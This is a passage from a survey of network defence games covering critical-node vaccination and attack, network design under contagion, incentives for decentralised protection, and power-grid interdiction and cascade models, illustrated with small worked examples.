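The shortfall was measured only on games that the exact algorithm finished within two hours, with budgets of at most three nodes per move. On these random networks, joint planning took 4 to 19 times as long as separate planning and saved a few per cent more nodes. In the example with one late protection, separate planning saves 9 nodes instead of 11, a shortfall of 18 per cent. A defender whose network has a few exposed hubs may therefore gain more from joint planning than these averages suggest.

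The size limits are typical of the field. According to Nabli and colleagues, methods for defender-attacker-defender games with yes-or-no choices in the last move usually handle up to about a hundred nodes and fewer than five attacker picks. Exact methods for the ordinary critical node problem, in which a single player deletes nodes to break up a network, can handle up to about a thousand nodes if the network is very sparse.

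### The polynomial hierarchy

The three-stage game is hard partly because of the form of its underlying question. When the attack is already known, the question is whether some protection saves at least K nodes. Anyone can check a proposed protection quickly by tracing the infection and counting the survivors, so this question is in NP, the class of questions for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check.

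The attacker must decide whether there is an attack such that every protection saves fewer than K nodes. A proposed attack is no longer quick to check in general, because the check has to cover every possible protection. Questions of the form "is there X such that for every Y" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. The full game adds the vaccination stage, so the question becomes whether there is a vaccination such that for every attack there is a protection that saves at least K nodes. Questions of this form make up Σ₃ᵖ. Each further alternation between "is there" and "for every" moves up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, which has NP as its first level. A problem is complete for a class, and so among the hardest in it, if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time.

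Nabli and colleagues classified each part of the game. In the unit case, every node has the same value and costs the same to vaccinate, infect or protect. In the weighted case, values and costs can differ between nodes. On a directed network, infection may be able to cross an edge in only one direction.

| Part of the game | Undirected, unit | Undirected, weighted | Directed, unit | Directed, weighted |
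|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect against a known attack | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Attack, no late protection | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Attack, then protect | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Vaccinate, then attack | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Full game | NP-hard | Σ₃ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |

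The one polynomial entry is the attack problem on an undirected network with unit costs. A single infected node infects its whole connected component, so the attacker infects one node in each of the k largest components. The defender can therefore evaluate a vaccination in polynomial time, which is why "vaccinate, then attack" is only NP-complete on these networks, even though it has the form of a Σ₂ᵖ problem.

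Directed edges make the attacker's problem harder because the regions that two infected nodes can reach can partly overlap, whereas on an undirected network they are either identical or separate. Weights make the problem hard even on a network without edges, because the attacker must choose the most valuable set of nodes within its budget. This is the knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items.

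When the defender can respond, weights make the game Σ₂ᵖ-complete even on a star. In Nabli and colleagues' proof, the hub is so valuable that the attacker has to infect it first. The infection then spreads to every leaf the defender doesn't protect. The attacker uses the rest of its budget to infect leaves directly so the defender can't save them, and the defender protects the most valuable set of remaining leaves its budget allows. This is a knapsack problem in which an opponent first removes some of the items. The result is discouraging because many hard network problems become easy on trees, and a star is one of the simplest.

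A hard subgame does not always make the whole game hard. If the defender's budget covers vaccinating every node, the answer is obvious, however hard the attacker's problem would have been. Still, many entries in the table follow from others, because unit costs are a special case of weighted costs and undirected networks are a special case of directed ones. Nabli and colleagues also found polynomial algorithms for the protection stage on certain classes of network.

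The entries marked only "hard" are lower bounds, and for the unit case they left open the full game's exact level in the polynomial hierarchy. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the polynomial hierarchy* (2024) proved that the full game is Σ₃ᵖ-complete even with unit costs and values. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on encoding a knapsack problem in the weights. The paper also classifies the complexity of a well-known problem of planning defences for power grids.

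In 2022, Nabli and colleagues knew of only about a dozen natural problems that were complete for Σ₃ᵖ. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) made such results much easier to obtain with a general theorem that upgrades existing NP-completeness proofs. An ordinary proof translates one problem into another while keeping the yes-or-no answer the same. The theorem also requires the translation to preserve the solutions, so that each item in the old problem has a counterpart in the new one. Blocking an item in one game then blocks its counterpart in the other, so the new game is at least as hard as the old one. *The Complexity of Blocking All Solutions* (2025) extended the method to games in which every blocked item counts equally toward the opponent's limit.

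*Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (2026) goes beyond games with a fixed number of moves to the class PSPACE, which includes games whose number of rounds grows with the size of the input. But the method doesn't extend to counting problems. Games with random spread, such as the counterinsurgency game, have an added difficulty because computing even one expected payoff is a counting problem.

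### What these results mean in practice

Deciding whether an integer program of polynomial size has a solution is in NP, because a computer can quickly check a proposed solution against the constraints. A general method for turning a Σ₂ᵖ-complete game into such a program would therefore make Σ₂ᵖ equal to NP and collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its first level. Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, though nobody has proved it. Likewise, a compact two-stage version of a Σ₃ᵖ-complete game would collapse the hierarchy to its second level.

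The three-stage game is therefore unlikely to have a reformulation that a standard solver can handle as a single problem. Exact methods have to generate attacks as they run, and in the worst case the number of attacks they generate is exponential.

Completeness does not determine how long the list of possibilities will be for a particular network. Nabli and colleagues cite a Σ₂ᵖ-complete game in which one player deletes nodes to break up the largest group of connected nodes. An exact algorithm solves it on networks of up to 100,000 nodes within a few seconds, because good bounds eliminate most of the possibilities. Knapsack games with an opponent are also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and exact methods solve them efficiently with up to 500 items. The three-stage critical node game has no comparable shortcut so far, and this explains its limit of about a hundred nodes better than its complexity class does.

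General-purpose solvers can also handle games of this form. The user writes the constraints and specifies which player sets each variable and in what order. Hartisch and Chew (2025), in *An Expansion-Based Approach for Quantified Integer Programming*, solve such games by starting with an almost empty version of the game and adding the opponent's countermoves one at a time. To find the best value, their solver repeatedly checks whether the defender can achieve a given target, halving the range of possible targets each time. Such methods tend to work well when the players alternate only a few times, as they do here.

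*A Search-Based Algorithm for Multistage Robust Discrete Linear Optimization and its Implementation* (Hartisch and Lorenz, 2022) presents Yasol, a solver that instead searches the tree of possible moves, as chess programs do. If one reply shows that a move is worse than a known alternative, the solver skips the remaining replies. In a game with 20 yes-or-no decisions, it needs to examine only 2,047 of about a million possible outcomes in the best case. Yasol was competitive with a specialised method on a protection-and-interdiction problem. Hartisch and Lorenz argue that worst-case hardness is a poor reason to give up on exact methods, because decades of work have produced effective tools for NP-hard problems that once seemed intractable.

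### Learned heuristics

Nabli and Carvalho trained a neural network to play both sides of the three-stage game. They split each move into single picks, so a defender with three vaccinations makes three choices in a row. Training starts at the end of the game and works backwards. When one pick remains, a computer can find the position's exact value by trying every node. The network learns to predict these values, and its predictions help evaluate positions with two picks left, then three, and so on. The training positions are generated with random picks because the best earlier picks are not yet known.

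The order of training affects accuracy. On small random networks, the values found by this method differed from the exact ones by 0.5 per cent on average, compared with 3.3 per cent for a similar method without the staged training and 14.5 per cent for a more conventional form of reinforcement learning.

Nabli and Carvalho then trained the system for about a week on networks of 20 to 60 nodes. It solved a game in 0.4 seconds on average at 20 nodes and in 8.7 seconds at 100, and overall it was 185 times as fast as the exact method. Up to 80 nodes, its values were within 5 per cent of the optimum on average. At 100 nodes, the average error was 49.6 per cent, or 17.8 per cent without one extreme case among the 85. The system also becomes slow on large networks because it must evaluate every possible next pick.

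A vaccination can look better against the learned attacker than it would against an optimal one, because the learned attacker may also play badly. Nabli and Carvalho warn that the estimated value of a vaccination can be too high or too low, and that its true value is known only when the remaining moves are solved exactly. Their error percentages therefore aren't directly comparable with the shortfall from separate planning, which was calculated with the attack and protection solved exactly. A defender could use the learned system to propose vaccinations quickly and then test the most promising ones with an exact solver.

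In *Network Interdiction Goes Neural*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) write two-player interdiction problems as integer programs and train a neural network on the programs' variables and constraints. They report that this helps the network generalise, because the input has the same structure that mathematical solvers exploit.

### When connections are worth keeping

In the critical node game, connections harm the defender because they carry the infection, but in a communication network the defender wants to preserve them. Arulselvan, Chinchuluun and Pardalos (2025), in *A bilevel critical node detection problem*, study a two-stage game with this second objective. The defender first immunises some nodes, and then the attacker, who knows which ones, removes some of the others. The defender tries to maximise the number of pairs of nodes that remain connected after the most damaging removal.

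Suppose five nodes form a row, and each player picks one. Without immunisation, the attacker removes the middle node and leaves two connected pairs, one on each side. If the defender immunises the middle node, the attacker's best choice is the second or fourth node. Removing either leaves three nodes joined, which makes three connected pairs.

The middle node would also be the best one to vaccinate against an infection, because vaccination would stop the infection from passing through it, whereas immunity to removal keeps the route through it open. In other networks, the two goals favour different nodes. If five nodes are all joined to one another, removing one leaves the other four fully connected, so the group needs little protection against removal. The same group is very vulnerable to infection, because one infected node can infect all the others directly.

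Arulselvan and colleagues solve the game by first dropping the requirement that the attacker choose the most damaging removal. The solver can then pick whichever removal suits the defender, which gives an optimistic bound on the surviving connectivity. A branch-and-bound search divides the possible choices into smaller groups and discards those whose bound is too low. It also rules out solutions in which the attacker's removal isn't a best response to the immunised nodes. Additional inequalities tighten the bounds.

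## Designing the network as well as its defences

In the connectivity game just described, the defender values the links between nodes but has to take the network as it is. A company setting up a new computer system can also choose the links, weighing their usefulness against the risk of contagion. Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, defence, and contagion in networks*, model this choice as a zero-sum game between an attacker and a designer, who acts as the defender.

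### The designer's game

The designer has *n* nodes and *d* units of defence. It decides which nodes to link and how to divide the defence among the nodes. The attacker sees the network and its defences, then places *a* units of attack on nodes. Like the attacker in Waniek and colleagues' game, it chooses where the attack spreads, steering the units that succeed towards further nodes.

An undefended node falls to any attack. If the attacker sends a units against a node with d units of defence, it captures the node with probability

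a^γ / (a^γ + d^γ)

where γ is a positive number that sets how much an advantage in resources matters. Three units against one succeed three quarters of the time if γ is 1 and nine tenths of the time if γ is 2. The loser's units disappear, while the winner keeps its own and can use them again. Economists call this rule a Tullock contest.

The designer wants the surviving network to be as valuable as possible. A connected group of x nodes is worth f(x), and the network's value is the sum of its groups' values. The main assumption is that f is convex, meaning that each extra node adds more value than the one before, so a connected group is worth more than the same nodes split into separate groups. A common choice is f(x) = x², called Metcalfe's law. It applies, for example, if every node holds one piece of information that is worth 1 to each node in its group. Ten connected nodes are then worth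 100, and two separate groups of five are worth 50 in total.

### Why a protected hub does well

Goyal and Vigier's main result is that the best network is often a star with all the defence at the hub. *Conflict and Networks*, a survey by Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier (2015), illustrates the argument with a twelve-node example in which the defender and the attacker have four units each.

On the star, the attacker first takes four undefended leaves with one unit each, then sends all four units against the hub. The forces are equal, so the hub holds half the time, whatever γ is. If it holds, eight connected nodes survive, worth 64 under Metcalfe's law. If it falls, every other node falls too, so the star is worth 32 on average.

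Suppose the designer instead links two hubs, each with five leaves and two units of defence. The attacker takes two leaves of each hub and then attacks each hub with two units. There are three possible results:

- Both hubs hold, with probability 1/4, and eight connected nodes survive, worth 64.
- Both hubs fall, with probability 1/4, and nothing survives.
- One hub falls, with probability 1/2, along with its leaves. The two winning units then attack the other hub, which holds half the time. If it does, four nodes survive, worth 16.

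The average is 16 + 4 = 20, well below 32. Splitting the defence makes it more likely that part of the network survives, but half the nodes are worth only a quarter as much as all of them. The split also lets attacking units that win at one hub attack the other, so the two-hub network would do worse even if the designer only counted surviving nodes, with an average of three against the star's four.

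The attacker can match the proportions in which the designer divides the defence. If a designer with four units puts three on one hub and one on another, an attacker with eight can send six and two, so each hub is outnumbered two to one, just as a single hub would be. Goyal and Vigier extend this argument to all connected networks. They prove that the protected star is either the best connected network or arbitrarily close to the best, for any convex value function and any γ, provided that the attacker's budget is a whole multiple of the designer's and the network is large enough. The star is strictly the best when losing a single node always removes a sizeable share of the total value, as it does if every extra node doubles the value.

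Network scientists had warned that networks with hubs are fragile, because an attacker can break them up by removing a few nodes. Dziubiński and colleagues point out that hubs are much more attractive when the designer can defend them, because the designer can then concentrate limited defences in one place.

### When other designs do better

The theorem compares only large, connected networks. Goyal and Vigier also identify conditions under which several hubs or several separate components are optimal. A heavily outnumbered designer, for example, may do better without links. Suppose the attacker has eight units, the designer has one, γ is 1 and there are again twelve nodes. On the protected star, the attacker captures eight leaves, and the hub then survives one time in nine. If it survives, the four remaining nodes are worth 16, so the expected value is about 1.8. Twelve unlinked, undefended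 nodes would leave four survivors worth 1 each, or 4 in total. With thousands of nodes, the star is better again, because it keeps about a ninth of the full value, while undefended groups of equal size keep at most a thirty-second.

*Robust Networks*, an earlier version of Goyal and Vigier's work, covers the case of a designer who has no defences. The designer should split the network into groups of equal size, because the attacker always targets the largest. The more nodes the attacker can seed, the smaller the groups should be. With twelve nodes and Metcalfe's law, the best design against one seed is two groups of six, which leaves a network value of 36, while the best against two seeds is four groups of three, which leaves 18.

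When both budgets are large compared with the number of nodes, a dense network with dispersed defence does better than the star. One example has four nodes and four units on each side. In this earlier version, an attack cannot spread into a node that has at least one unit of defence. On the protected star with γ = 1, the attacker takes the three leaves and uses its last unit on the hub, leaving survivors worth 0.8 on average. If the designer instead links all four nodes to one another and defends each with one unit, the attacker's best reply is to attack each with one unit. Every node then has an even chance of surviving, and the survivors are worth 5 on average.

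Separation is attractive because damage spreads. Dziubiński and colleagues describe a similar game in which the attacker removes up to k nodes, the damage does not spread, and the designer needs the remaining nodes to stay connected. In that game, a designer without defences adds links instead. With ten nodes and k = 2, every node needs at least three links, so the network needs at least 15. A star with a protected hub needs only 9, so it is cheaper if protecting a node costs less than six links.

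The star also depends on a hub the designer can trust. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) studies an attacker who works with some of the nodes. Protecting the hub may achieve nothing if it is one of those nodes.

### When links have value of their own

The main challenge to the protected star comes from valuing the network differently. In Goyal and Vigier's game, value depends only on how many nodes are connected, so a star of ten nodes is worth as much as ten nodes all linked to one another. Stupak (2023), in *Secure and efficient networks*, values each node by its number of links, on the grounds that direct contact is more useful than contact through an intermediary. The designer pays for each link. The attacker sees the network and strikes one node, while the designer secretly protects one or more. An unprotected target is lost, but the attack does not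 spread.

With ten nodes, the star's hub is worth 9 and each leaf 1, for a total of 18. The fully linked network is worth 90. If the designer can protect one node and both sides randomise optimally, the expected loss is about 1 on the star and 8.1 on the fully linked network. The star is much safer, but if links are free, the designer keeps about 17 on the star and almost 82 on the fully linked network. Each link adds 2 to the total value, and the star is the better choice only when a link costs more than about 1.8.

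Stupak finds that the protected star is the most secure connected network but usually not the best for the defender. When defences are scarce, the best design is often a fully linked core with a sparse periphery. This model also leaves out contagion and hides the defence from the attacker, but the reversal comes from the change in how nodes are valued, since the star is still the safest network and loses only on value. The result is less useful as a guide to cascades because, if the attack could spread, hitting any unprotected node of the full network would bring down every node except the protected one.

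### When each node decides for itself

In many networks nobody can order the nodes to protect themselves. Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal, in *Individual Security, Contagion, and Network Design*, let the designer choose only the links. Each node then decides whether to buy strong protection at a cost c. The attacker sees which nodes are protected and infects one node, and the infection is certain to spread. Survivors share the value of their group equally, so under Metcalfe's law a node in a group of x receives x. The designer wants to maximise the nodes' total payoff, net of protection costs.

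With 30 nodes, a designer who could also dictate protection would protect every node when c is below 2.03. Between 2.03 and 616, the designer would build a star and protect only the hub. Above 616, the designer would build two unprotected groups of 15 and accept the loss of one group.

If protection costs 100, the star with a protected hub would be worth 29² − 100 = 741. But the hub's own share is only 29, so it will not protect itself at that cost, and neither would any other node on any network. The designer therefore has to settle for the two unprotected groups, which are worth 225 because only one survives. The hub under-protects because it ignores the benefit to everyone else.

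When protection costs 10 per node, the danger is over-protection. The star is worth 831 when only its hub is protected. But a leaf that expects to be attacked gains by protecting itself, because it then keeps 29 − 10 = 19 instead of nothing, and the attacker moves on to another leaf, which faces the same choice. Once every node is protected, the network is worth 900 − 300 = 600.

Whether this happens depends on how predictable the attacker is. If it picks a leaf at random, each leaf has a 1 in 29 chance of being hit, which is too small a risk to justify paying 10 for protection. In *Contagion Risk and Network Design*, an earlier version of the work, Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal (2015) allowed only fixed targets and concluded that on a star either every node protects itself or none does. The later version allows random targets, and protecting the hub alone can then be stable at costs between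 2.03 and 29. Full protection is also stable at those costs, so the designer cannot count on the better outcome.

Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, find both problems in a model where nodes care only about their own survival, so neither problem depends on the value of connections. Each node chooses its probability of being immune, at a rising cost. A gatekeeper is a node that lies on every path between two others. When the attack strikes at random, a gatekeeper's investment also shields the nodes behind it, which then invest less themselves. Each node decides how much to spend based on how well its gatekeepers shield it, although the best amount depends on how much it shields others. When an attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging target, a node that invests more pushes the attack towards others, which invest more in response, so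 total spending can exceed the best level.

### Repairing incentives through design

A designer can reduce over-protection by giving the attacker another target. In the 30-node example with c = 20, full protection is worth only 300. Cerdeiro and colleagues instead split the network into a star of 23 nodes and a separate group of 7. No node in the small group buys protection, because it costs 20 and a node's share is at most 7. The hub of the star buys protection because the attacker would otherwise strike it. With the hub protected, taking a leaf destroys 23² − 22² = 45 and taking the small group destroys 49, so the attacker takes the small group. The leaves therefore have no reason to buy protection, and the nodes end up with 529 − 20 = 509.

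Another problem is that nodes may protect themselves only if others do. Suppose c is 2 and all 30 nodes are linked to one another. If only one node protects itself, it survives alone and gets a share of 1 at a cost of 2. All the nodes may therefore stay unprotected, and the attacker then takes the whole network. On a star, the hub would protect itself even if no other node did, because the attacker could then take at most one leaf and the other 29 nodes would stay connected. Cerdeiro and colleagues generalise this idea with sparse networks in which at least one critical node has a reason to protect itself even if no others do, and its protection gives others a reason to protect themselves too.

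Under Metcalfe's law, the proportional loss from leaving protection to the nodes shrinks as a well-designed network grows. With 1,000 nodes and c = 20, full protection is worth 980,000, less than 2 per cent below the best possible plan. This result depends on the choice of links. Dziubiński and Goyal (2014) show in *How to Defend a Network* that decentralised protection can lead to large losses when the links are already fixed.

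### Several defenders with several targets each

Security agencies and power companies usually protect many sites each. Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Multidefender Security Games*, study several such defenders facing one attacker, who sees the probability with which each defender covers each target. They first consider targets that cannot affect one another and find that defenders have a strong incentive to over-protect, because a defender whose coverage is slightly above the lowest avoids the attack altogether.

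Suppose ten defenders have one target each, worth 10, and full coverage costs 5 per target. Each defender raises its coverage above the others' until all ten cover their targets with certainty, at a total cost of 50. With no protection, they would have lost one target, worth 10. The ratio of these two costs grows in proportion to the number of defenders. Lou and colleagues show that the ratio stays below a constant in a more general version, where covered and unattacked targets can have values other than zero.

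They then let failures spread by an independent cascade and computed approximate equilibria for up to 64 defenders. Protection now also helps the neighbours, which encourages under-protection. When failures spread easily, dividing the network among a moderate number of defenders led to significant under-investment, but dividing it among many could bring the result close to the optimum. When failures did not spread easily, adding defenders increased over-investment. Merging or splitting security agencies can therefore help or do harm, depending on the network.

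Having several defenders also undermines a standard assumption about commitment. When there is one defender, modellers often assume that an attacker who is indifferent between targets chooses the one the defender prefers. Two defenders may prefer different targets, in which case the assumption no longer determines which one the attacker chooses.

### Networks that nodes build for themselves

Nodes may choose their links as well as their protection, as they do in peer-to-peer networks. In a model that Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues published in 2016, each node can buy links and immunity at fixed prices. The attacker then infects one node, and the infection spreads through unprotected nodes. A surviving node's payoff is the number of survivors in its group, including itself, minus what it spent.

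Some links serve only to divert the attack. *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich, 2025) gives an example in which the attacker wants to minimise the value left after the attack. Without the link, one node would end up in a group of 2. If it buys a link to a group of 7 unprotected nodes, that group becomes the better target and the node ends up in a group of 11. The link is worth almost 9 to the buyer, even though the nodes it leads to are certain to be destroyed.

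Despite such behaviour, the networks are robust. Without an attack, a stable network with n nodes and at least one link gives its nodes a total payoff of n² minus an amount that grows only in proportion to n. In November 2025, Doubez and colleagues proved the same bound for stable networks under attack, as long as they contain at least one link and one immune node. It holds whether the attacker infects as many nodes as possible, strikes an unprotected node at random or minimises the remaining value. The earlier bound for the first two kinds of attack allowed losses of order n^(5/3). Ignoring constants, a network of 1,000 nodes could lose 100,000 out of a million under the earlier bound and 1,000 under the new one.

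For the attacker who minimises the remaining value, the proof shows that every sufficiently large stable network of this kind is connected and that the attacker can destroy at most one node, without splitting the rest. Links and immunity cost only an amount proportional to n, so nearly all of the n² remains. The bound does not cover a network with no links, which can also be stable and is worth at most n.

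Doubez and colleagues also constructed an attacker who does far more harm by valuing the surviving groups differently. Against this attacker, a network with nine nodes in one group and all others isolated can be stable. When a link and immunity each cost 6, the total payoff is only n + 17, or 1,017 for 1,000 nodes, compared with roughly a million against the other attackers. The attack destroys one isolated node, and almost all of the lost value comes from links that nobody buys.

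## Attacks meant to trigger cascading blackouts

In the cascades described so far, failure passes from a node to its neighbours. In a blackout, the load from a failed power line shifts at once to other lines, and the next one to overload may be hundreds of kilometres away. A defender therefore cannot contain a blackout just by protecting the nodes around the first failure, and the most damaging targets are not always the best-connected ones.

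### How a blackout spreads

Electricity follows physical laws, so a grid operator cannot simply choose its route. Most models of grid attacks use the DC approximation, a simplified version of the equations for alternating current. Each node i has a phase angle θᵢ, and the flow from i to j is (θᵢ − θⱼ)/x, where x is the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes the flow. The power entering each node must equal the power leaving it. Given the generators' output and the customers' demand, these equations determine the flow on every line, even if it exceeds the line's capacity.

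Suppose three lines run by separate routes from a power station to a city that uses 150 megawatts (MW). Each line can carry up to 90 MW. Lines 1 and 2 have the same reactance and line 3 has twice as much, so line 3 carries half as much power as each of the others.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flow (MW) | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| After line 1 fails | – | 100 | 50 |
| After line 2 trips | – | – | 150 |

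When line 1 fails, the other two have a combined capacity of 180 MW, more than the 150 MW the city needs. But the power still splits two to one, so line 2 gets 100 MW, overheats and trips. Line 3 then gets all 150 MW and trips as well, and the city loses power. The operator could have prevented this by quickly cutting the city's supply by 15 MW. Lines 2 and 3 would then have carried 90 and 45 MW. Cutting off some customers to save the rest is called load shedding.

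The estimated damage from losing line 1 therefore depends on the model. It is 0 MW if power can take any route with spare capacity, as freight can in the 1955 railway study. It is 15 MW if the operator sheds load in time, and 150 MW if the cascade runs unchecked.

*The Unfolding and Control of Network Cascades* (2017) notes that a person catches influenza only from an infected contact, whereas a power station can fail when none of its close neighbours has. In the western US blackout of 2 July 1996, failures jumped hundreds of kilometres at several points, as a map in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) shows. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2014) reports similar jumps in Southern California in 2011.

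*Power Grid Vulnerability to Geographically Correlated Failures* (2012) simulates such cascades in rounds, which repeat until no line is overloaded. Each round balances supply and demand within every connected part of the grid, recalculates the flows and removes the overloaded lines. The paper proves that one failure can cause the next at any distance, and that a large initial failure can do less damage than a smaller one contained in it. In simulations on the western US grid, cascades that began with several failures in one area often skipped the slow start typical when only a few lines fail, which would leave operators less time to shed load.

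Removing a line can even increase how much power a grid can carry. *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2009) gives an example in which two lines with equal reactance join the same two points, one with a capacity of 100 MW and the other of 10 MW. The power splits equally, so together they can carry only 20 MW before the smaller line overloads. If an attacker cut the smaller line, the larger one could carry 100 MW.

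### Attack, then re-dispatch

The best-known attack model for power grids leaves cascades out. In *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004) let an attacker with a limited budget disable lines, transformers, generators or substations. The operator sees the damage and re-dispatches, which means resetting the generators and shedding load so that no line is overloaded. The problem is:

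max over attacks A within budget of [ min over the operator's responses to A of the cost of generation and lost supply ]

Salmeron and colleagues tested the model on a standard 24-node grid with a demand of 2,850 MW. With a budget of 6, an attack on six lines cut off 1,373 MW of demand at first, while an attack on three lines and a substation cut off 1,258 MW. They assumed that a line takes three days to repair and a substation 32, so the second attack did more harm in the long run. The most harmful plan they found cut supply by about 558,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) over the whole repair period. When they ruled out attacks on the two substations that plan relied on, the worst attack they found cut supply by about 272,000 MWh.

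These results came from a heuristic, so worse attacks may exist. The 2009 paper replaced the heuristic with a method that puts upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, much as the cutting-plane methods do for protect-then-seed games. After evaluating a trial attack, the program assumes that any other attack can increase the loss by at most the power flowing through the additional components that attack disables. In the three-line example, this limits the loss from an attack on line 1 to 60 MW, though the true loss is 15 MW. The program uses these limits to choose the next trial attack.

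The method also assumes that restoring a component never makes matters worse, an assumption that fails in the example with the 100 MW and 10 MW lines. Salmeron and colleagues acknowledge this but found no violation of their limits in thousands of rounds. In about an hour, the program came within 1 per cent of the optimum for long-term damage on a model of a US regional grid with about 5,000 nodes. For the immediate loss of power, the remaining gap averaged 6.5 per cent.

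They leave out cascades because operators can overcome the effects within hours or days, while a destroyed transformer may take weeks or months to replace. In the three-line example, losing the city's entire 150 MW for 10 hours amounts to 1,500 MWh, far less than the 11,520 MWh lost if the city is 15 MW short for 32 days. The argument is weaker when the attacker only switches equipment off, because then there is little to replace and the cascade may account for most of the harm. The 2004 paper explicitly excludes cyber-attacks on control systems.

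### The N−k problem

Engineers usually plan a grid to withstand the loss of any single component, a standard called N−1. The N−k problem is to determine whether losing k or fewer components can bring the system down. Bienstock and Verma (2009), in *The N−k Problem in Power Grids*, treat it as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker cuts lines and the operator responds. They fix the share of demand that the operator must still serve and look for the smallest attack that makes this impossible. They do this rather than fix the number of lines the attacker can cut, partly because one more cut can greatly increase the damage. For example, two cuts might reduce supply by 5 per cent and three by 50 per cent.

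The model also lets the operator turn generators off, which most earlier models did not allow. Suppose generator 1 must produce at least 2 units whenever it runs, and an attack leaves it with a single line of capacity 1. If the generator has to stay on, the operator has no workable response and the attack counts as a success. If the operator can turn it off, a second generator can still supply 4 of the 6 units of demand.

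The solution method is again a cutting-plane loop. The attacker proposes the smallest attack not yet ruled out, and any set of generators that survives it is used to create the next constraint. On a 118-node test grid with 186 lines, removing two lines could push supply below 92 per cent of demand, removing three could push it below 88, and removing four could push it below 84. The program took just over two hours to prove that removing four lines could not push supply below 80 per cent. An exhaustive search would have had to check about 48 million sets of four lines. On an artificial grid with 98 nodes, the slowest case took more than three days.

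Cutting more lines does not always help the attacker. Bienstock and Verma constructed a grid in which one particular cut defeats the operator but no pair of cuts does. After the single cut, the operator can run only one of two generators, and whichever it chooses sends more power to one group of customers than they can use. A second cut changes how the power splits, so the operator can deliver all of the power. The operator in this model can't switch lines off; if it could, it could make the second cut itself.

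This model is static, as Bienstock and Verma say, so it shows whether a workable state exists after the attack but not whether the grid would reach it before more lines tripped. In their second model, the attacker raises the resistance of many lines within a budget to maximize the overload on some line, while generation and demand stay fixed. The second model comes closer to finding the trigger for a cascade and can handle much larger grids, but it doesn't follow what happens after the overload.

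Probabilistic N−k models assign each component a probability of failure and weight the damage by its likelihood. In the three-line example, losing either line 1 or line 2 results in a loss of 15 MW after re-dispatch. If line 1 fails with probability 0.02 and line 2 with probability 0.1, a planner worried about storms would strengthen line 2 first, but one who expects a deliberate attack has no reason to prefer either. A related approach keeps the attacker but makes success uncertain. Bienstock and Verma cite a network-flow model in which each attack on a link succeeds only with some probability and the attacker minimises the expected flow.

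### Deciding what to fortify

The trilevel problem of grid defence adds an earlier move by the defender, who makes some lines invulnerable. The attacker then disables other lines, and the operator re-dispatches to leave as little demand unserved as possible. The model still doesn't include cascades.

Fortification can have increasing returns. In the three-line example, suppose the attacker can cut one line. Cutting line 1 or 2 causes a 15 MW loss, while cutting line 3 causes none because lines 1 and 2 then carry 75 MW each. Fortifying only line 1 doesn't help because the attacker cuts line 2 instead. Fortifying both reduces the loss to zero. A defender who chooses protections one at a time by their immediate benefit would see no benefit in fortifying either line.

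This problem has three moves, like the game of vaccination, attack and protection, but it is one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the polynomial hierarchy* proves that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if every line costs the same to fortify. The last stage adds no level because the operator only has to solve a linear program. This argument would not apply if the operator could also turn generators on and off, as in Bienstock and Verma's model.

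The proof uses a star-shaped grid with one generator in the middle and a separate line to each customer. The defender first makes some lines impossible to attack, and the attacker then cuts off as much demand as its budget allows. This is again the knapsack game with an opponent. Power cannot reroute on a star, so the problem is hard because of the choice of targets, not the physics. The proof requires that some lines use more of the attacker's budget than others. Most researchers who solve the problem in practice assume that every line uses the same amount, and the paper leaves the complexity of that version open.

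Salmeron and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they could not yet solve trilevel models for grids of realistic size. They suggested that a utility draw up several affordable protection plans and use the two-stage model to find the worst attack against each.

### A game with an explicit cascade

In *Power Grid Defense Against Malicious Cascading Failure*, Shakarian, Lei and Lindelauf (2014) make the cascade part of the game. They are especially concerned with cyber-attacks, because utilities often run old software and cannot update every substation at once.

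Some nodes in the model grid produce power, some consume it and others only pass it on. Each consumer draws on its nearest producer, and its demand divides equally among the shortest paths between them. A line's capacity is (1 + α) times its normal load, so at α = 0.5 every line can carry 50 per cent more than its normal load. The attacker chooses up to kₐ nodes to destroy and the defender chooses up to k_d to harden, neither seeing the other's choice. Attacks on hardened nodes fail. After successful attacks, loads shift to the shortest surviving paths and overloaded lines fail, and this repeats until the grid is stable. The attacker's payoff is the number of consumers left with no path to any producer.

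Hardening a node only stops the attacker from destroying it directly. The node can still lose power in the cascade, so hardening is the weaker kind of protection.

Shakarian and colleagues worked out when each side can find its best response quickly. If the attacker has a single known plan and the defender can harden every node in it, the defender does so. If the attacker strikes one node at random with known odds, the defender multiplies the damage from losing each node by its chance of being hit and hardens the nodes with the highest results. In the other cases they studied, the defender's problem is NP-complete. The attacker's problem is easy with one target and NP-complete in general.

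In the proof that the defender's problem is hard, each consumer connects to several producers, and the attacker can strike all the producers. The defender must harden a small number of producers so that every consumer keeps at least one. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. The lines in the proof have enough spare capacity that none overloads, so the game is hard even without a cascade.

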